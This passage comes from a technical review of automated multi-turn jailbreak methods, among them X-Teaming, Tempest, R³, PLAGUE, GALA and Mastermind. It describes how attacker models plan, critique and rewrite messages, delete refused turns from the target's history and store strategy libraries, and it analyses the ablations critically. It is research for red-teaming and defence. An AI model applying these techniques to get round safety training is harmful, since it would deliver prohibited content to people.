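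Yang and colleagues compared the full method with a version that only sent the prepared questions. On 50 requests, the full method raised success from 42% to 96% against Vicuna, from 28% to 68% against GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 4% to 28% against Llama 2. The full method could run for up to 20 iterations, while the prepared conversations had at most five turns, so these gains combine the effects of feedback, rewriting, backtracking and a longer search. PAIR, which rewrites single messages, reached 100%, 60% and 10% on the same requests and targets. Much of the improvement may therefore come from retrying with any kind of feedback.

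If a judge scores replies from 1 to 5, an attacker can learn that a polite deflection scored lower than a partial answer, even though neither met the goal. The score doesn't explain the difference. A written critique offers a reason, but it is a guess, because the judge can't see the target's internal states and refusals often give no specific cause. A persuasive but wrong critique could mislead the attacker more than a bare score would.

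### X-Teaming's four roles

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) divides the attack among four components, each using a language model. The planner prepares 50 plans for each request, and the program picks ten at random to try. Each plan gives the attacker a character to play, a setting, an approach and a course for the conversation. The attacker writes messages to carry out the plan. The verifier scores each reply from 1 to 5 and explains the score. The prompt optimizer rewrites a message when the reply to it scores lower than the reply at the previous step of the plan.

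X-Teaming's optimizer uses TextGrad, which improves a text by repeatedly criticizing and revising it. The criticism draws on the verifier's score and explanation. The optimizer stops when the score is at least as high as at the previous step or when it has used up its tries, four by default. The program then adds the best-scoring version and the reply to it to the running history. If a plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it based on the conversation so far.

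Rahman and colleagues tested how much each setting mattered by using HarmBench's validation requests to attack a Llama-3-8B model that had extra safety training on multi-turn attacks.

| Setting varied | Held fixed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans per request | 7 turns, no optimizer | 70.7 with 10 plans, 97.6 with 40, no further gain with 50 |
| Turns per conversation | 10 plans, no optimizer | 19.5 with 2 turns, 92.7 with 8, 87.8 with 10 |
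| Optimizer tries per step | 10 plans, 7 turns | 70.7 with none, 92.7 with 1, 97.6 with 2, 90.2 with 3 or 4 |

The percentages all match whole numbers out of 41, so the test set probably had 41 requests, and the drop from 97.6% to 90.2% is a difference of three requests. Rahman and colleagues say that third and fourth tries are often unnecessary because the optimizer stops once the score recovers. That would explain a plateau but not a decline, which may be due to chance.

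The optimizer's 22-point gain from a single try can't come from a larger query budget, which many ablations don't control for. Every rewrite counts towards the seven-turn limit, so the optimizer doesn't let an attack send more messages. However, without the optimizer, the attack moved to the next step of its plan after a falling score, so the experiment compares rewriting with moving on. Showing what the criticism adds would require another condition, in which the attacker rewords the message without any criticism.

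Other rows of the table also make it harder to attribute the gain to the criticism. With the optimizer off, allowing an eighth turn raised success from 70.7% to 92.7%, exactly as much as one optimizer try did. Forty plans without rewriting did as well as ten plans with two optimizer tries. More turns or more plans can apparently substitute for better rewriting, at least on this target.

### RACE and Tempest

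RACE, introduced in *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), presents a harmful request as a series of harmless-looking reasoning problems. It treats the conversation as a state machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them. When the attack fails to reach the next stage, a component called rejection feedback uses the failure to help the attack recover. Another component chooses questions by how much information they are likely to yield, and a third rehearses them on a substitute for the target model.

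Removing rejection feedback lowered RACE's success rate by up to 12.0%. Removing the information-based choice of questions lowered it by up to 14.0%, and removing the rehearsal lowered it by up to 8.0%. These are the largest drops observed, so they don't show each part's typical contribution. Removing rejection feedback may also remove retries, in which case the 12.0% drop would include the effect of retrying.

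*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) makes more use of replies that are neither refusals nor successes. It describes a tree search that keeps several conversations about the same request open at once. A judge gives each reply a partial-compliance score from 0 to 10, and the program keeps the branches with the highest totals and drops those where the target has conceded little or nothing. It also collects concessions from every branch and uses them in later messages on all of them. An AI system called Zochi devised the method, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, which people then checked.

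Tempest succeeded on 41% of JailbreakBench requests against GPT-4 with one branch and on 97% with five. Zhou and Arel credit part of the method's efficiency to sharing between branches, but they report no version with five branches and no sharing. That control matters because extra attempts alone might explain most of the gain. If each branch were an independent attempt with a 41% chance on every request, five branches would succeed at least once on $1 - 0.59^5$, or roughly 93%, of requests.

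The true figure for independent branches would probably be lower, because requests differ in difficulty. In the same study, Crescendo succeeded on 31.7% of requests with one attempt and 70.9% with ten. If all requests had been equally hard, ten attempts would have succeeded on about 98%. So sharing and pruning may well have contributed to Tempest's 97%, but the extra branches alone could explain much of the rise.

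### Borderline cases

Tempest prompts its attacker to reason before each message by examining the last reply, deciding whether the target complied or refused, choosing a tactic and writing the message. This counts as reflection only if the attacker diagnoses why the target responded as it did, rather than just noting a refusal and switching tactics. In one of Zhou and Arel's examples, the attacker infers from an immediate refusal that the target has strong training against direct requests, and changes its approach accordingly. That is reflection, but it may be short-lived, since the algorithm adds only the message and reply to the branch and has no stated step for keeping the reasoning.

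X-Teaming's optimizer, by contrast, receives a reason for the low score and uses it to rewrite the message that received that score. The algorithm then stores the winning message, its reply and its score, but not the verifier's explanation. By the definition used here, this is refinement guided by a critique. It would be reflection if the attacker also read the explanation when writing later turns.

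The choice of attacker model complicates any test of this boundary. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, may diagnose a failure without being told to, so deleting the reflection prompt may not stop the diagnosis.

Revising a plan counts as planning, whatever prompted the revision. The bandit-based planner that Li and colleagues tested switches plans by score and never states a reason, so it plans without reflecting. An attacker can also reflect without changing its plan, for example by concluding that one badly chosen word caused a refusal and avoiding that word from then on. If it concludes that the whole approach makes the target suspicious and drops that approach, it has both reflected and planned. An experiment that disables the diagnosis in that case may also disable the revision, and the measured loss would then come from removing both.

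Refinement and planning can overlap too. When the target refuses a step in FITD, the attack may insert an intermediate question to smooth the transition. Zhang and colleagues classify this as refinement because it repairs a local failure. But it also adds a step that was not in the original plan, so under the stricter definition used here it is a small revision of the plan.

### Does reflection only buy more attempts?

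An attacker that reflects also tries again, and trying again helps even when the attacker has learned nothing. Some of the apparent benefit of reflection may therefore come from retrying, and PAIR offers some support for this. Chao and colleagues found that a chain of attempts was most likely to succeed on its first or second prompt, with diminishing returns after that, and that the attacker got stuck repeating itself in very long chains. They therefore settled on 30 parallel chains of at most three prompts each, which relies more on fresh starts than on learning from a long record of failures.

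Budget limits have a similar effect on multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues allowed each method up to 50 messages to the target, then cut this to ten with no restarts. Against GPT-5, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8% and Chain of Attack's from 81.1% to 45.9%, with each method scored by its own judge. Crescendo, which also backtracks and rewords, barely changed, going from 24.1% to 24.8%. The size of the drop seems to depend on how much a method relies on restarts or repeated backtracking.

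There is also evidence that feedback can give the attacker useful information. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) describes an attacker that writes prompts guided by a text, which other models criticise and revise. Each prompt has a loss, a number that is lower for more effective prompts. After a revision, the attacker was more likely to write low-loss prompts and less likely to write high-loss ones, though only approximately. Drawing another prompt without revising the text would leave those probabilities unchanged. The result doesn't show how many extra successes the feedback brings for a given number of messages.

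An ablation in *Reject, Remember, Retry* comes close to measuring that. In one condition, the program deletes a failed exchange from both the target's history and the attacker's input, so the attacker doesn't know that anything failed. The other condition uses the same judge, random seeds and query budget, and differs only in giving the attacker the judge's explanation of the failure. Any difference in results therefore comes from the explanation, but the explanation also reveals that the turn failed, and a bare refusal flag might help just as much.

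A fuller experiment would fix the number of messages, the judge and the backtracking rule, and vary only what the attacker receives after a failure:

- nothing, so that it draws a new message without knowing about the failure;
- a notice that the turn failed;
- a critique of the failed turn;
- a critique of similar length from a different failed conversation.

The gap between the first two conditions would measure the value of knowing that a turn failed. The mismatched critique is a placebo that gives the attacker as much to read and as much encouragement to change its wording, but the wrong diagnosis. If the genuine critique did no better than the mismatched one, the benefit of reflection would come from variety or extra text. If it did clearly better with the same number of messages, the diagnosis itself would be helping.

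## Memory within one conversation

A diagnosis helps in later turns only if the attacker still has it when writing those messages. The attacker could keep the whole conversation, but it would then reread more text before every message, and much of that text may be irrelevant to what to ask next. The attacker can also edit the target's conversation history. Of two studies from October 2026, one varies what the attacker remembers, and the other varies how much of the conversation the target sees.

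### The target's history and the attacker's memory

The loop in its simplest form gives both sides the same history, $H_{t-1}$. Zhang and colleagues use this form, and their benchmark has no module for memory. Many attacks need a second symbol. Let $M_t$ be what the attacker retains after turn $t$. Then

$$q_t = A(x, M_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = T(q_t \mid H_{t-1}).$$

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, treat the editing of $H$ as a design choice of its own, independent of whether the attack follows a script or reacts to replies. If $K_t$ is the set of turns that the attacker has left in place, the target's history is

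$$H_t = \{(q_i, r_i) : i \in K_t\}.$$

If the party guest sends four questions and deletes the third after a refusal, then $K_4 = \{1, 2, 4\}$, but his own notes can still include all four.

Even when nobody deletes any of the conversation, the attacker usually has more information than the target. DialTree, the attacker in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), takes the whole dialogue, the goal and its own reasoning as input, and the target can't access the goal or the reasoning.

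Separate histories for the attacker and target go back at least to the original Crescendo by Russinovich and colleagues, whose attacker keeps refused questions in its log after they are removed from the target's history. Novikova and colleagues instead describe Crescendo's attacker as reading the same shortened history as the target, which leaves it with no record of the refused question. That may be true of the version they tested, but not of the original. The original judge also writes an explanation of each verdict, but the attacker never receives it.

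### Transcript, summary and compact state

A full transcript preserves the whole conversation, but it grows with every turn. If each exchange takes up $\ell$ tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), the attacker rereads $(t-1)\ell$ tokens before turn $t$, and $\ell n(n-1)/2$ tokens in total over $n$ turns. For 20 exchanges of 300 tokens each, the total is 57,000 tokens.

A running summary, such as Crescendo's log, adds a condensed entry for each reply, so it still grows every turn. A compact state has a fixed maximum size, and a model rewrites it after every turn. With a cap of 300 tokens, the attacker would read at most 6,000 tokens of state over the same twenty turns, although writing the state also takes computation.

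The forms also differ in what they make easy to find. The party guest's transcript would contain the assistant's whole paragraph about the buffet. His running summary might say that he asked about food and heard about green cupcakes, then asked about the director and learned nothing. A compact state would be organised around his next decision: the film is under two hours long, green may be a clue, questions about the film's makers fail, and he hasn't yet tried the decorations. He couldn't later recover anything the compact state left out.

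Work on ordinary agents suggests that choosing which stored notes to show an agent, and when, matters as well as storing them. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a separate memory agent keeps a bank of notes and decides when to remind the acting agent of them. Showing the acting agent the whole bank at every step worked better than having no memory agent, but scored 2.8 points lower than selective reminders on average across three kinds of task. Those agents weren't attacking anything, so the result is only indirect evidence about jailbreak attacks.

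### R³: reject, remember, retry

Novikova and colleagues' R³ system gives the attacker a compact state instead of the conversation transcript. Each turn, the attacker model writes a message based on the task, the state and the turn number, and the target model answers. A judge model returns a success flag, a risk score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation. A fourth language model then updates the state, which records the attack's progress, what the target has disclosed, which approaches it refused and why, and which approaches remain open.

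The program stops when the judge reports success. Otherwise it compares the risk score $R_t$ with the last accepted score, $R^*$, and rejects the turn if

$$R_t \le R^* \quad\text{and}\quad c < C,$$

where $c$ counts the retries used so far and $C$ is the limit. To reject a turn is to backtrack, but the state model records the exchange in either case. If the last accepted reply scored 30 and the next two score 25 and 45, the program deletes the reply that scored 25, keeps the one that scored 45, and raises the bar to 45. When the retries run out, it accepts every further turn whatever the score.

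This split between the two records can cause errors. In one successful conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attacker's second message praises an earlier description that is missing from the target's history, probably because the program had deleted it.

Novikova and colleagues compared R³ with Crescendo, ActorAttack and GOAT, an attack that escalates by drawing on a fixed list of strategies. They ran each method with a smaller and a larger Mistral model as the attacker, and used the same judge and the same cap of 20 messages per run for all of them. The tasks were the 15 from the original Crescendo paper and 90 from HarmBench, 15 in each of six categories. The table gives ASR@5 in per cent for R³ with the larger attacker, next to the best result of any other method with either attacker.

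| Target | HarmBench: R³ | HarmBench: best other | Crescendo tasks: R³ | Crescendo tasks: best other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 15.6 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1 | 13.3 | 53.3 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.8 | 13.3 | 46.7 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.1 | 12.2 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 26.7 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7 | 6.7 | 60.0 | 26.7 |

On HarmBench, R³ at least doubled the best competing rate on five of the six targets. The results on the Crescendo tasks are less certain, since each task is worth 6.7 points and R³ leads by only one task on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest gain Novikova and colleagues highlight, 53 points, is over ActorAttack. R³ never leads the strongest competitor on the same target by more than about 33 points.

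Extra sampling is unlikely to explain R³'s HarmBench lead on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B, because one run of R³ beat five runs of every other method on these targets. (Novikova and colleagues count four such targets in their discussion, but their results support three.) Weak baselines are a more serious concern. The version of Crescendo in this test used yes-or-no verdicts without percentages, and its instructions omitted the original's example attacks. With the larger attacker, it succeeded on only 6.7% of HarmBench tasks against GPT-4o in five runs, far below the rate Zhang and colleagues measured under different conditions.

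R³ using the smaller attacker model also beat every other method using the larger model on all six HarmBench targets. Novikova and colleagues regard this as their central evidence that what an attacker reads matters more than how capable it is. But R³ also differs from the other methods in its instructions, its feedback and its rule for deleting turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the compact state.

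The test has other limits. All six targets date from 2024, both attackers come from one model family, and there are only 105 tasks. A single judge both guides the attack and decides whether it has succeeded. Feng and colleagues warn in *SEMA-Auto* that an attack which stops as soon as its own judge accepts a reply can benefit from the judge's mistakes. In R³, the judge assesses up to 20 replies per run and could wrongly accept any of them, and the state model reads the judge's explanations. In the successful conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge reported success but gave a risk score of just 35.

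### Remembering failures or compressing them

Novikova and colleagues tested three reduced versions of R³ with the larger attacker to find out which parts matter. They ran each version against Llama-3-8B on the 15 Crescendo tasks and against GPT-4o on the 90 HarmBench tasks, then averaged the two success rates.

| Version | What the attacker reads | Program deletes rejected turns | ASR@5 (%) | Tokens per task |
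|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Whole system | Compact state | Yes | 51.1 | 6,092 |
| Written feedback | Transcript, plus the judge's reasons for rejections | Yes | 48.3 | 6,277 |
| Forgetful | Transcript without the rejected turns | Yes | 36.1 | 7,570 |
| No rejection | Compact state | No | 35.6 | 6,201 |

Giving the attacker a record of its rejected turns, which it otherwise lacked, raised success by 12.2 points. Replacing the transcript and feedback with a compact state added only 2.8 points. Most of the measured benefit therefore comes from the record of rejected turns.

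The 2.8-point gap is also too small to trust. The average gives the 15 Crescendo tasks the same total weight as the 90 HarmBench tasks, so one Crescendo task moves it by 3.3 points and one HarmBench task by 0.6. One extra success on the Crescendo tasks and one fewer on HarmBench would produce the gap. The 12.2-point gap is more reliable, although four Crescendo tasks could account for it.

Remembering failures isn't enough either. In the version without rejection, the compact state still recorded every refusal, but the target could also see the refusals, and success was as low as in the forgetful version. The attack seems to benefit only when a failure is removed from the target's history but kept in the attacker's memory. Novikova and colleagues didn't test an attacker that shares one complete transcript with the target and deletes nothing, so the ablation can't show what deletion achieves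 without the compact state.

The attacker with the compact state used 3% fewer tokens than the one with written feedback and 20% fewer than the forgetful attacker, even though the forgetful attacker's transcript left out the rejected turns. Novikova and colleagues suggest that the forgetful attacker kept writing similar messages, which would also explain its lower success.

Compression can also harm an attack. In one failed attack on GPT-4o, the task was to produce a racist manifesto, but by the tenth turn the attacker was asking about the craftsmanship of a Swedish folk instrument. Novikova and colleagues explain that the state records whatever topic the target last engaged with as the productive direction, and gradually loses the original goal. The attacker's own notes therefore cause the intent drift, which is a different cause from the ones *SEMA* describes.

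### A score that marks engagement

R³ deletes turns on the assumption that a higher risk score means the attack is closer to success. X-Teaming relies on a similar assumption when it rewrites a message after the score falls. Novikova and colleagues checked this assumption against their logs. They grouped turns by risk score and counted how often the same run succeeded at a later turn.

On HarmBench, later success was two to five times as likely once the risk score rose above the lowest band (0 to 20). Further increases added little, and in most combinations of benchmark and target, turns in the top band (80 to 100) were less likely than average to lead to success. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen turn from a run that later succeeds has a higher score than one from a run that doesn't, and it ranges from 0.5 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. The risk score's AUC was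 between 0.59 and 0.70 on HarmBench and about 0.5 on the Crescendo tasks. An attacker can thus use the score to detect that the target has begun to engage with the task, but hardly to judge how much remains to be done.

Under the acceptance rule, a reply that scores 90 without counting as a success hinders the rest of the run, because almost no later reply can beat it and the program uses up its remaining retries on rejections. Runs that reached the top band without succeeding went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for runs whose best score was between 40 and 60. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since the judge may be harder to satisfy on tasks where a reply scores 90 and still fails.

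The program rejected about half of all turns. Only 15–21% of rejections led directly to an accepted turn, and between 68% and 94% of multi-turn runs used up all their retries. R³ therefore resembles repeated sampling with a memory of earlier attempts more than it resembles steady improvement.

### Refusals that stay in the history

R³ deletes failed turns partly to keep the target's refusals out of its context. Whether this helps an attacker may depend on the target. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested a sales technique on nine commercial models. The user makes a large request, the model refuses, and the user then asks for a smaller version of it. In the main test, the larger request demanded an insulting ranking of all institutions of a given type, and the smaller one asked for a negative opinion about one of them.

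Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 65.8% of the time when the refusal was still in the history, compared with 29.3% when it received that request alone. Three other Claude models also answered more often with the refusal present. Keeping the refusal lowered the rate from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Deleting it would therefore have made Opus 5 much less likely to answer and Gemini much more likely.

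These requests are far milder than the ones in jailbreak research. When Jordan used requests from public benchmarks that the models had themselves refused, no model became significantly more willing after a refusal, and Opus 5 became less willing by 13.3 points. For such requests, deleting refusals probably helps the attacker or at least does no harm. In the opinion test, opening with a harmless factual question lowered compliance on all nine models, so friendly context does not always help the attacker either.

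### The effective horizon

R³ deletes failed turns, but a conversation can also contain successful turns that are no longer needed. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) measured how much of an attack's history the target needs to see once the attacker has settled on its messages. They removed messages from the beginning of a finished attack and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies.

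Let $v_j$ be the judge's score at turn $j$ of the original attack, and $\tilde v_{j,k}$ the score after replaying only the last $k$ messages up to that turn. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that recovers the original score, within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$h_j = \min\{k : \tilde v_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\}.$$

Dividing $h_j$ by $j$ gives the share of the messages that suffices. In one five-turn attack that Wei and colleagues describe, the scores were 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. On replay, the last message alone scored only 4, but the last two together scored 5, so the effective horizon was 2 and the ratio was $2/5 = 0.4$.

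The measurements covered successful attacks of at most five turns by X-Teaming against Llama-3.3-70B and by TROJail against Llama-3.1-8B. For attacks of three or more turns, the average ratio of messages needed to messages sent was around 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger test of X-Teaming, 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.51, which is about two and a half of the five messages. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, and the averages were 0.73 and 0.68, so more than half of these attacks worked with the last message alone.

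The figure of about half should be treated with caution because the target's replies vary, so some short replays will succeed by luck. If the earlier messages made no difference and every replay had the same chance $\theta$ of recovering the original score, the shortest successful replay would have length $k$ with probability $\theta(1-\theta)^{k-1}$. With $\theta = 0.2$, and excluding attacks that no replay recovers, the average ratio would be 0.72 for two-turn attacks and 0.51 for five-turn attacks. X-Teaming's averages are almost exactly the same. In either case, the early messages are often unnecessary on replay, but the attacks may depend on even less of their history than the ratio suggests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates.

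### Continuing a failed attack from a shorter history

Wei and colleagues measured the ratio only on the two Llama models, but they tested a practical use of it on newer targets. They ran X-Teaming and ActorAttack for five turns on 159 HarmBench requests and gave the failed attacks up to five more turns. The attacker continued from the whole failed conversation, from its highest-scoring turn with all the history up to that point, or from the same turn with only the shortest history that recovered its score. The table gives X-Teaming's final success rates (%) for the four most recent targets.

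| Target | After five turns | Whole conversation | Best turn, full history | Best turn, shortest history |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9 | 34.0 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8 | 22.0 | 25.1 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 63.5 |

Going back to the best turn did little on its own. Across all six targets, including two older ones, X-Teaming scored 1.7 points higher when it went back than when it continued the whole conversation, and ActorAttack scored no higher. Cutting the history before that turn added another 6.9 points for X-Teaming and 5.0 for ActorAttack.

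Wei and colleagues attribute these further gains to the shorter history, but the replies also changed. To find the shortest history, the method replays the messages until new replies reach the old score, whereas an attacker that returns to the best turn with its full history apparently keeps the old replies. Replaying the full history with new replies would separate the two effects. The search for a short history also uses messages. ActorAttack sent an average of 8.6 messages per request with this method and 6.1 without it, so some of its gain may come from sending more messages. X-Teaming sent slightly fewer with the method because the continued attacks succeeded sooner.

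### Messages needed only for discovery

A message can be unnecessary when an attack is replayed but still have been needed to find the attack. Suppose the party guest hears about the green cupcakes and thinks of asking whether guests should come dressed as ogres. Another guest could ask that question in a new chat, without mentioning food, and learn just as much, but the first guest wouldn't have thought of it without hearing about the cupcakes.

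Wei and colleagues make this distinction, and their training experiment offers some support for it. TROJail rewards every message in a successful attack equally. When Wei and colleagues removed the final-outcome reward from messages before the effective horizon, the success rate fell in four of nine tests. When they only reduced that reward, and chose the best of three reduced levels for each target, the success rate rose in all nine tests, by 6.9 points on average. Choosing the best level may have favoured lucky training runs, since success against one target on StrongREJECT requests ranged from 58.8% to 90.2% across the three levels. Still, the drops in success after complete removal suggest that early messages help an attacker learn what to ask later.

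A trained attacker can also find shorter attacks directly. The attacker in *SEMA-Auto* decides after each reply whether it has succeeded and should stop. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its attacks succeeded 76.0% of the time in an average of 3.0 turns, compared with 54.8% for the best scripted attack, which always used seven. Most of the requests in this test had appeared in the attacker's training, so the rates may be lower on unfamiliar ones.

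The two October studies are consistent under the discovery argument because they concern different stages of an attack. In R³, forgetting failed turns hurts the attacker while it is still searching for a way forward. The effective horizon measures what the target must read after that search is over. An attacker could therefore benefit from keeping a long memory while showing the target a short history. The studies' results agree where they overlap. Deleting failed turns without remembering them gained R³ almost nothing over keeping them, and X-Teaming and ActorAttack gained little from returning to their best turn. Neither study varied the attacker's memory and the length of the target's successful history independently, so how the two interact is unknown.

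### Reward windows in defence training

Wei and colleagues also asked whether a defender needs to learn from distant turns. They used TurnGate, a monitor from *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026). TurnGate is trained to find the earliest turn at which delivering the target's reply would give the user enough to cause harm. Its training data contain branching attacks, similar but harmless conversations, and labels for the turn at which each attack becomes dangerous.

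The monitor passes or blocks each turn, and training gives it a reward $\rho_j$ for its decision at turn $j$. In a conversation of $n$ turns, the original method trains decision $i$ on the sum of all rewards from turn $i$ to the end. Wei and colleagues cut the sum off after $w$ further turns:

$$g_i = \sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+w,\,n)} \rho_j.$$

With $w = 0$, the monitor learns each decision only from that decision's own reward, while with $w = 1$ it also learns from the reward at the next turn.

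Longer windows mainly shifted the monitor's scores upwards without making it better at telling dangerous turns from safe ones. They seemed to help when every version of the monitor blocked at the same threshold, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers chose a suitable threshold for each version on separate data. A measure that combines leaving harmless conversations alone with blocking attacks at the right turn was then 0.661 for $w = 0$ and 0.664 for the full sum, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AUC for picking out dangerous turns, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.810 for $w = 0$ and 0.809 for the full sum.

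All these versions came from one training seed and one dataset, so the result may not hold for other monitors. The result also concerns only the rewards during training. The monitor still read the conversation so far before every decision, so the experiment does not support checking messages one at a time.

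## Learning that persists across conversations

R³'s attacker begins every run with an empty state, so it loses whatever it learned in the run before. An attacker with persistent learning keeps something from one attack and uses it in later ones. Let $L$ be a library of stored text, $g$ the rule that selects which entries the attacker reads, and $\theta$ the weights of the attacker model. Then

$$q_t = A_\theta\bigl(x,\; M_{t-1},\; g(L, x, M_{t-1})\bigr).$$

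Some systems learn by editing the library $L$ without changing the attacker's parameters $\theta$. Others train the attacker, which changes $\theta$ and requires no library. The lessons in $L$ are written out, whereas training can improve the attacker's questions without recording why they work.

A person can read a text library, delete a bad entry or give all of it to a different attacker model. The library needs rules for what to store, how to retrieve it and when to delete it. Weights can hold lessons that nobody has put into words, and these lessons take up no room in the attacker's input, but there is no simple way to remove a single lesson from the weights.

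### AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn predecessor

The strategy library originated in a single-turn attack, *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024). An attacker model sent repeated prompts while a scorer model rated the replies. The program then selected pairs of prompts from the log in which the second had scored higher, and a summarizer model described what had changed. Each library entry contains a name for the change, a short definition, an example and the gain in score.

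The program files each entry under the reply that the weaker prompt received. When the target later gives a similar reply, the program finds the closest matches and shows the attacker those with the largest gains. If even those gains were small, it presents the entries as approaches to avoid. The summarizer receives the existing definitions so that it doesn't repeat them, but the procedure has no step for deleting an entry.

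With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of HarmBench requests across eight target models. The best of the five other methods tested averaged 33.1%, using eight strategies written by people.

*PLAGUE* (2025) introduces a multi-turn attacker with its own library. It argues that only the strategies people had added at the start seemed to improve AutoDAN-Turbo, and that the value of newly discovered strategies remained unexplored.

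The results in *AutoDAN-Turbo* don't support the first claim, because human strategies helped less at the start of learning than later. When Liu and colleagues added seven published strategies to an empty library at the start, success rose by 0.6 to 2.0 points. It rose by 4.2 to 8.1 points when they added the same strategies after the attacker had stopped finding new ones.

One experiment by Liu and colleagues measured the value of adding newly discovered strategies to an existing library. Six attacker models extended a library of 21 strategies that Llama-2-7B had built, and success rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points across seven targets. When Llama-2-7B continued the search, it found no new strategies and its success rates barely changed. The new discoveries added less than human strategies did, although the two experiments started from different libraries. The contribution of the first 21 strategies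 is unknown, because measuring it would require running the same attacker without a library.

The criticism may partly reflect how *PLAGUE* ran AutoDAN-Turbo. *PLAGUE* gave it six rounds per request and two learning passes, while the original setup had up to 150 rounds and five passes. With so few rounds, the library has little chance to collect useful discoveries.

### PLAGUE: a library of successful conversations

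PLAGUE divides an attack into three phases. In the first, the Planner looks up past successes and writes a short plan for the new request. In the second, the Primer carries out every step except the last and adapts each message to the conversation so far. A scorer grades each reply against the current step rather than the prohibited request, to keep the conversation from drifting. If the grade is low, the program backtracks and the attacker receives feedback before trying again.

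In the last phase, the Finisher continues the prepared conversation and tries the original request repeatedly until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. Crescendo or GOAT can serve as the Finisher, so PLAGUE is partly a framework for older attacks. In the party example, the guest would first chat about the timetable and the food as planned, then use his remaining messages to ask about the film in different ways.

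After a successful attack, PLAGUE stores the strategy's name, its definition and the exact questions that worked. It indexes them by the request, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo indexes its entries by the target's reply. This change followed *PLAGUE*'s own tests, in which AutoDAN-Turbo seldom retrieved anything. The Planner receives up to two examples from similar past requests, with a random entry as a fallback if the search finds too few. The library starts with two strategies adapted from Crescendo's examples. *PLAGUE* describes no rule for discarding entries.

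Retrieval, the last part added in the system's ablation, raised the average StrongREJECT score by 0.04 on OpenAI's o3 and 0.03 on Claude Opus 4.1.

### GALA: lessons with different lifespans

*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes GALA, an attacker that learns in two ways. After a success, it looks for new tactics in the conversation and updates a guide to which tactics suit which type of request, which it can use for every later request. After a failure, it works out which wording caused trouble and writes suggestions for retrying that request only.

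Chen and colleagues argue that wording, unlike tactics, doesn't generalise, so keeping wording advice for long could do harm by fitting the attacker to one case. GALA therefore keeps this advice across conversations about the same request and then discards it, which makes it the most limited form of persistent learning. In the party guest example, he would remember not to say "director" when he came back to the same assistant an hour later.

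The attacker starts with six tactics that people had catalogued. Chen and colleagues tested its two kinds of learning on the 100 JailbreakBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B, allowing one retry per request. The success rate was 80% with neither kind, 83% with either one alone and 87% with both. If the runs were independent, the seven-point gain would be about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could account for it.

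When GOAT received the same six tactics, it scored 80% on the same target, matching GALA without learning. GALA's entire lead over GOAT, its strongest competitor on this target, therefore came from either learning or chance.

GALA also shows how errors can enter a library. The attacker decides whether it has succeeded, and that decision determines whether it extracts new tactics. Chen and colleagues ran a version with unlimited retries, which stops on a request only when the attacker believes it has succeeded. A separate judge accepted 91% of the results, so the attacker could have drawn lessons from false successes on about 9% of requests.

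### Mastermind: recombining distilled strategies

Unlike PLAGUE, which stores questions word for word, Li and colleagues' hierarchical attacker, Mastermind, stores only the general idea behind a successful conversation. It builds its library before the test by attacking a sandbox model, Llama 3.3 70B, with 200 requests that are not in the test sets. When a plan fails, the planner diagnoses the failure and writes another plan. When a plan succeeds, another model, the distiller, records the strategy in general terms, without the subject matter.

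This produces many near-duplicates. The program groups similar strategies, and the distiller merges each group into a smaller set. These steps repeat until the number of strategies stops falling, so Mastermind removes entries because they are redundant, without checking how well they work.

During an attack, the program searches for a good combination of strategies. If the library has $N$ entries, a combination is a list $c \in \{0,1\}^N$, where $c_i = 1$ means the planner should use strategy $i$. The search starts with combinations that worked on similar requests, then uses a genetic algorithm to breed new ones from the best so far. Each position in a new list comes from one of two parents with equal probability, and the program then flips a few positions at random.

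In a library of four strategies, the parents $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ produce children that, before any random flips, all use strategy 3 and never use strategy 2. Strategies 1 and 4 each have an even chance of appearing. The program can then test whether two strategies work better together than separately. But each test requires a conversation with the target, so the search also gives the attacker more attempts.

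Li and colleagues ran two ablations on GPT-5, each with 50 HarmBench requests, that give different estimates of how much the library helps. In the first, they added components step by step. The planner and controller succeeded on 56% of requests without stored knowledge and on 66% with the library and its search, a difference of five requests. In the second, they varied the library's size, and success rose from about 36% with no stored strategies to 66% with all of them.

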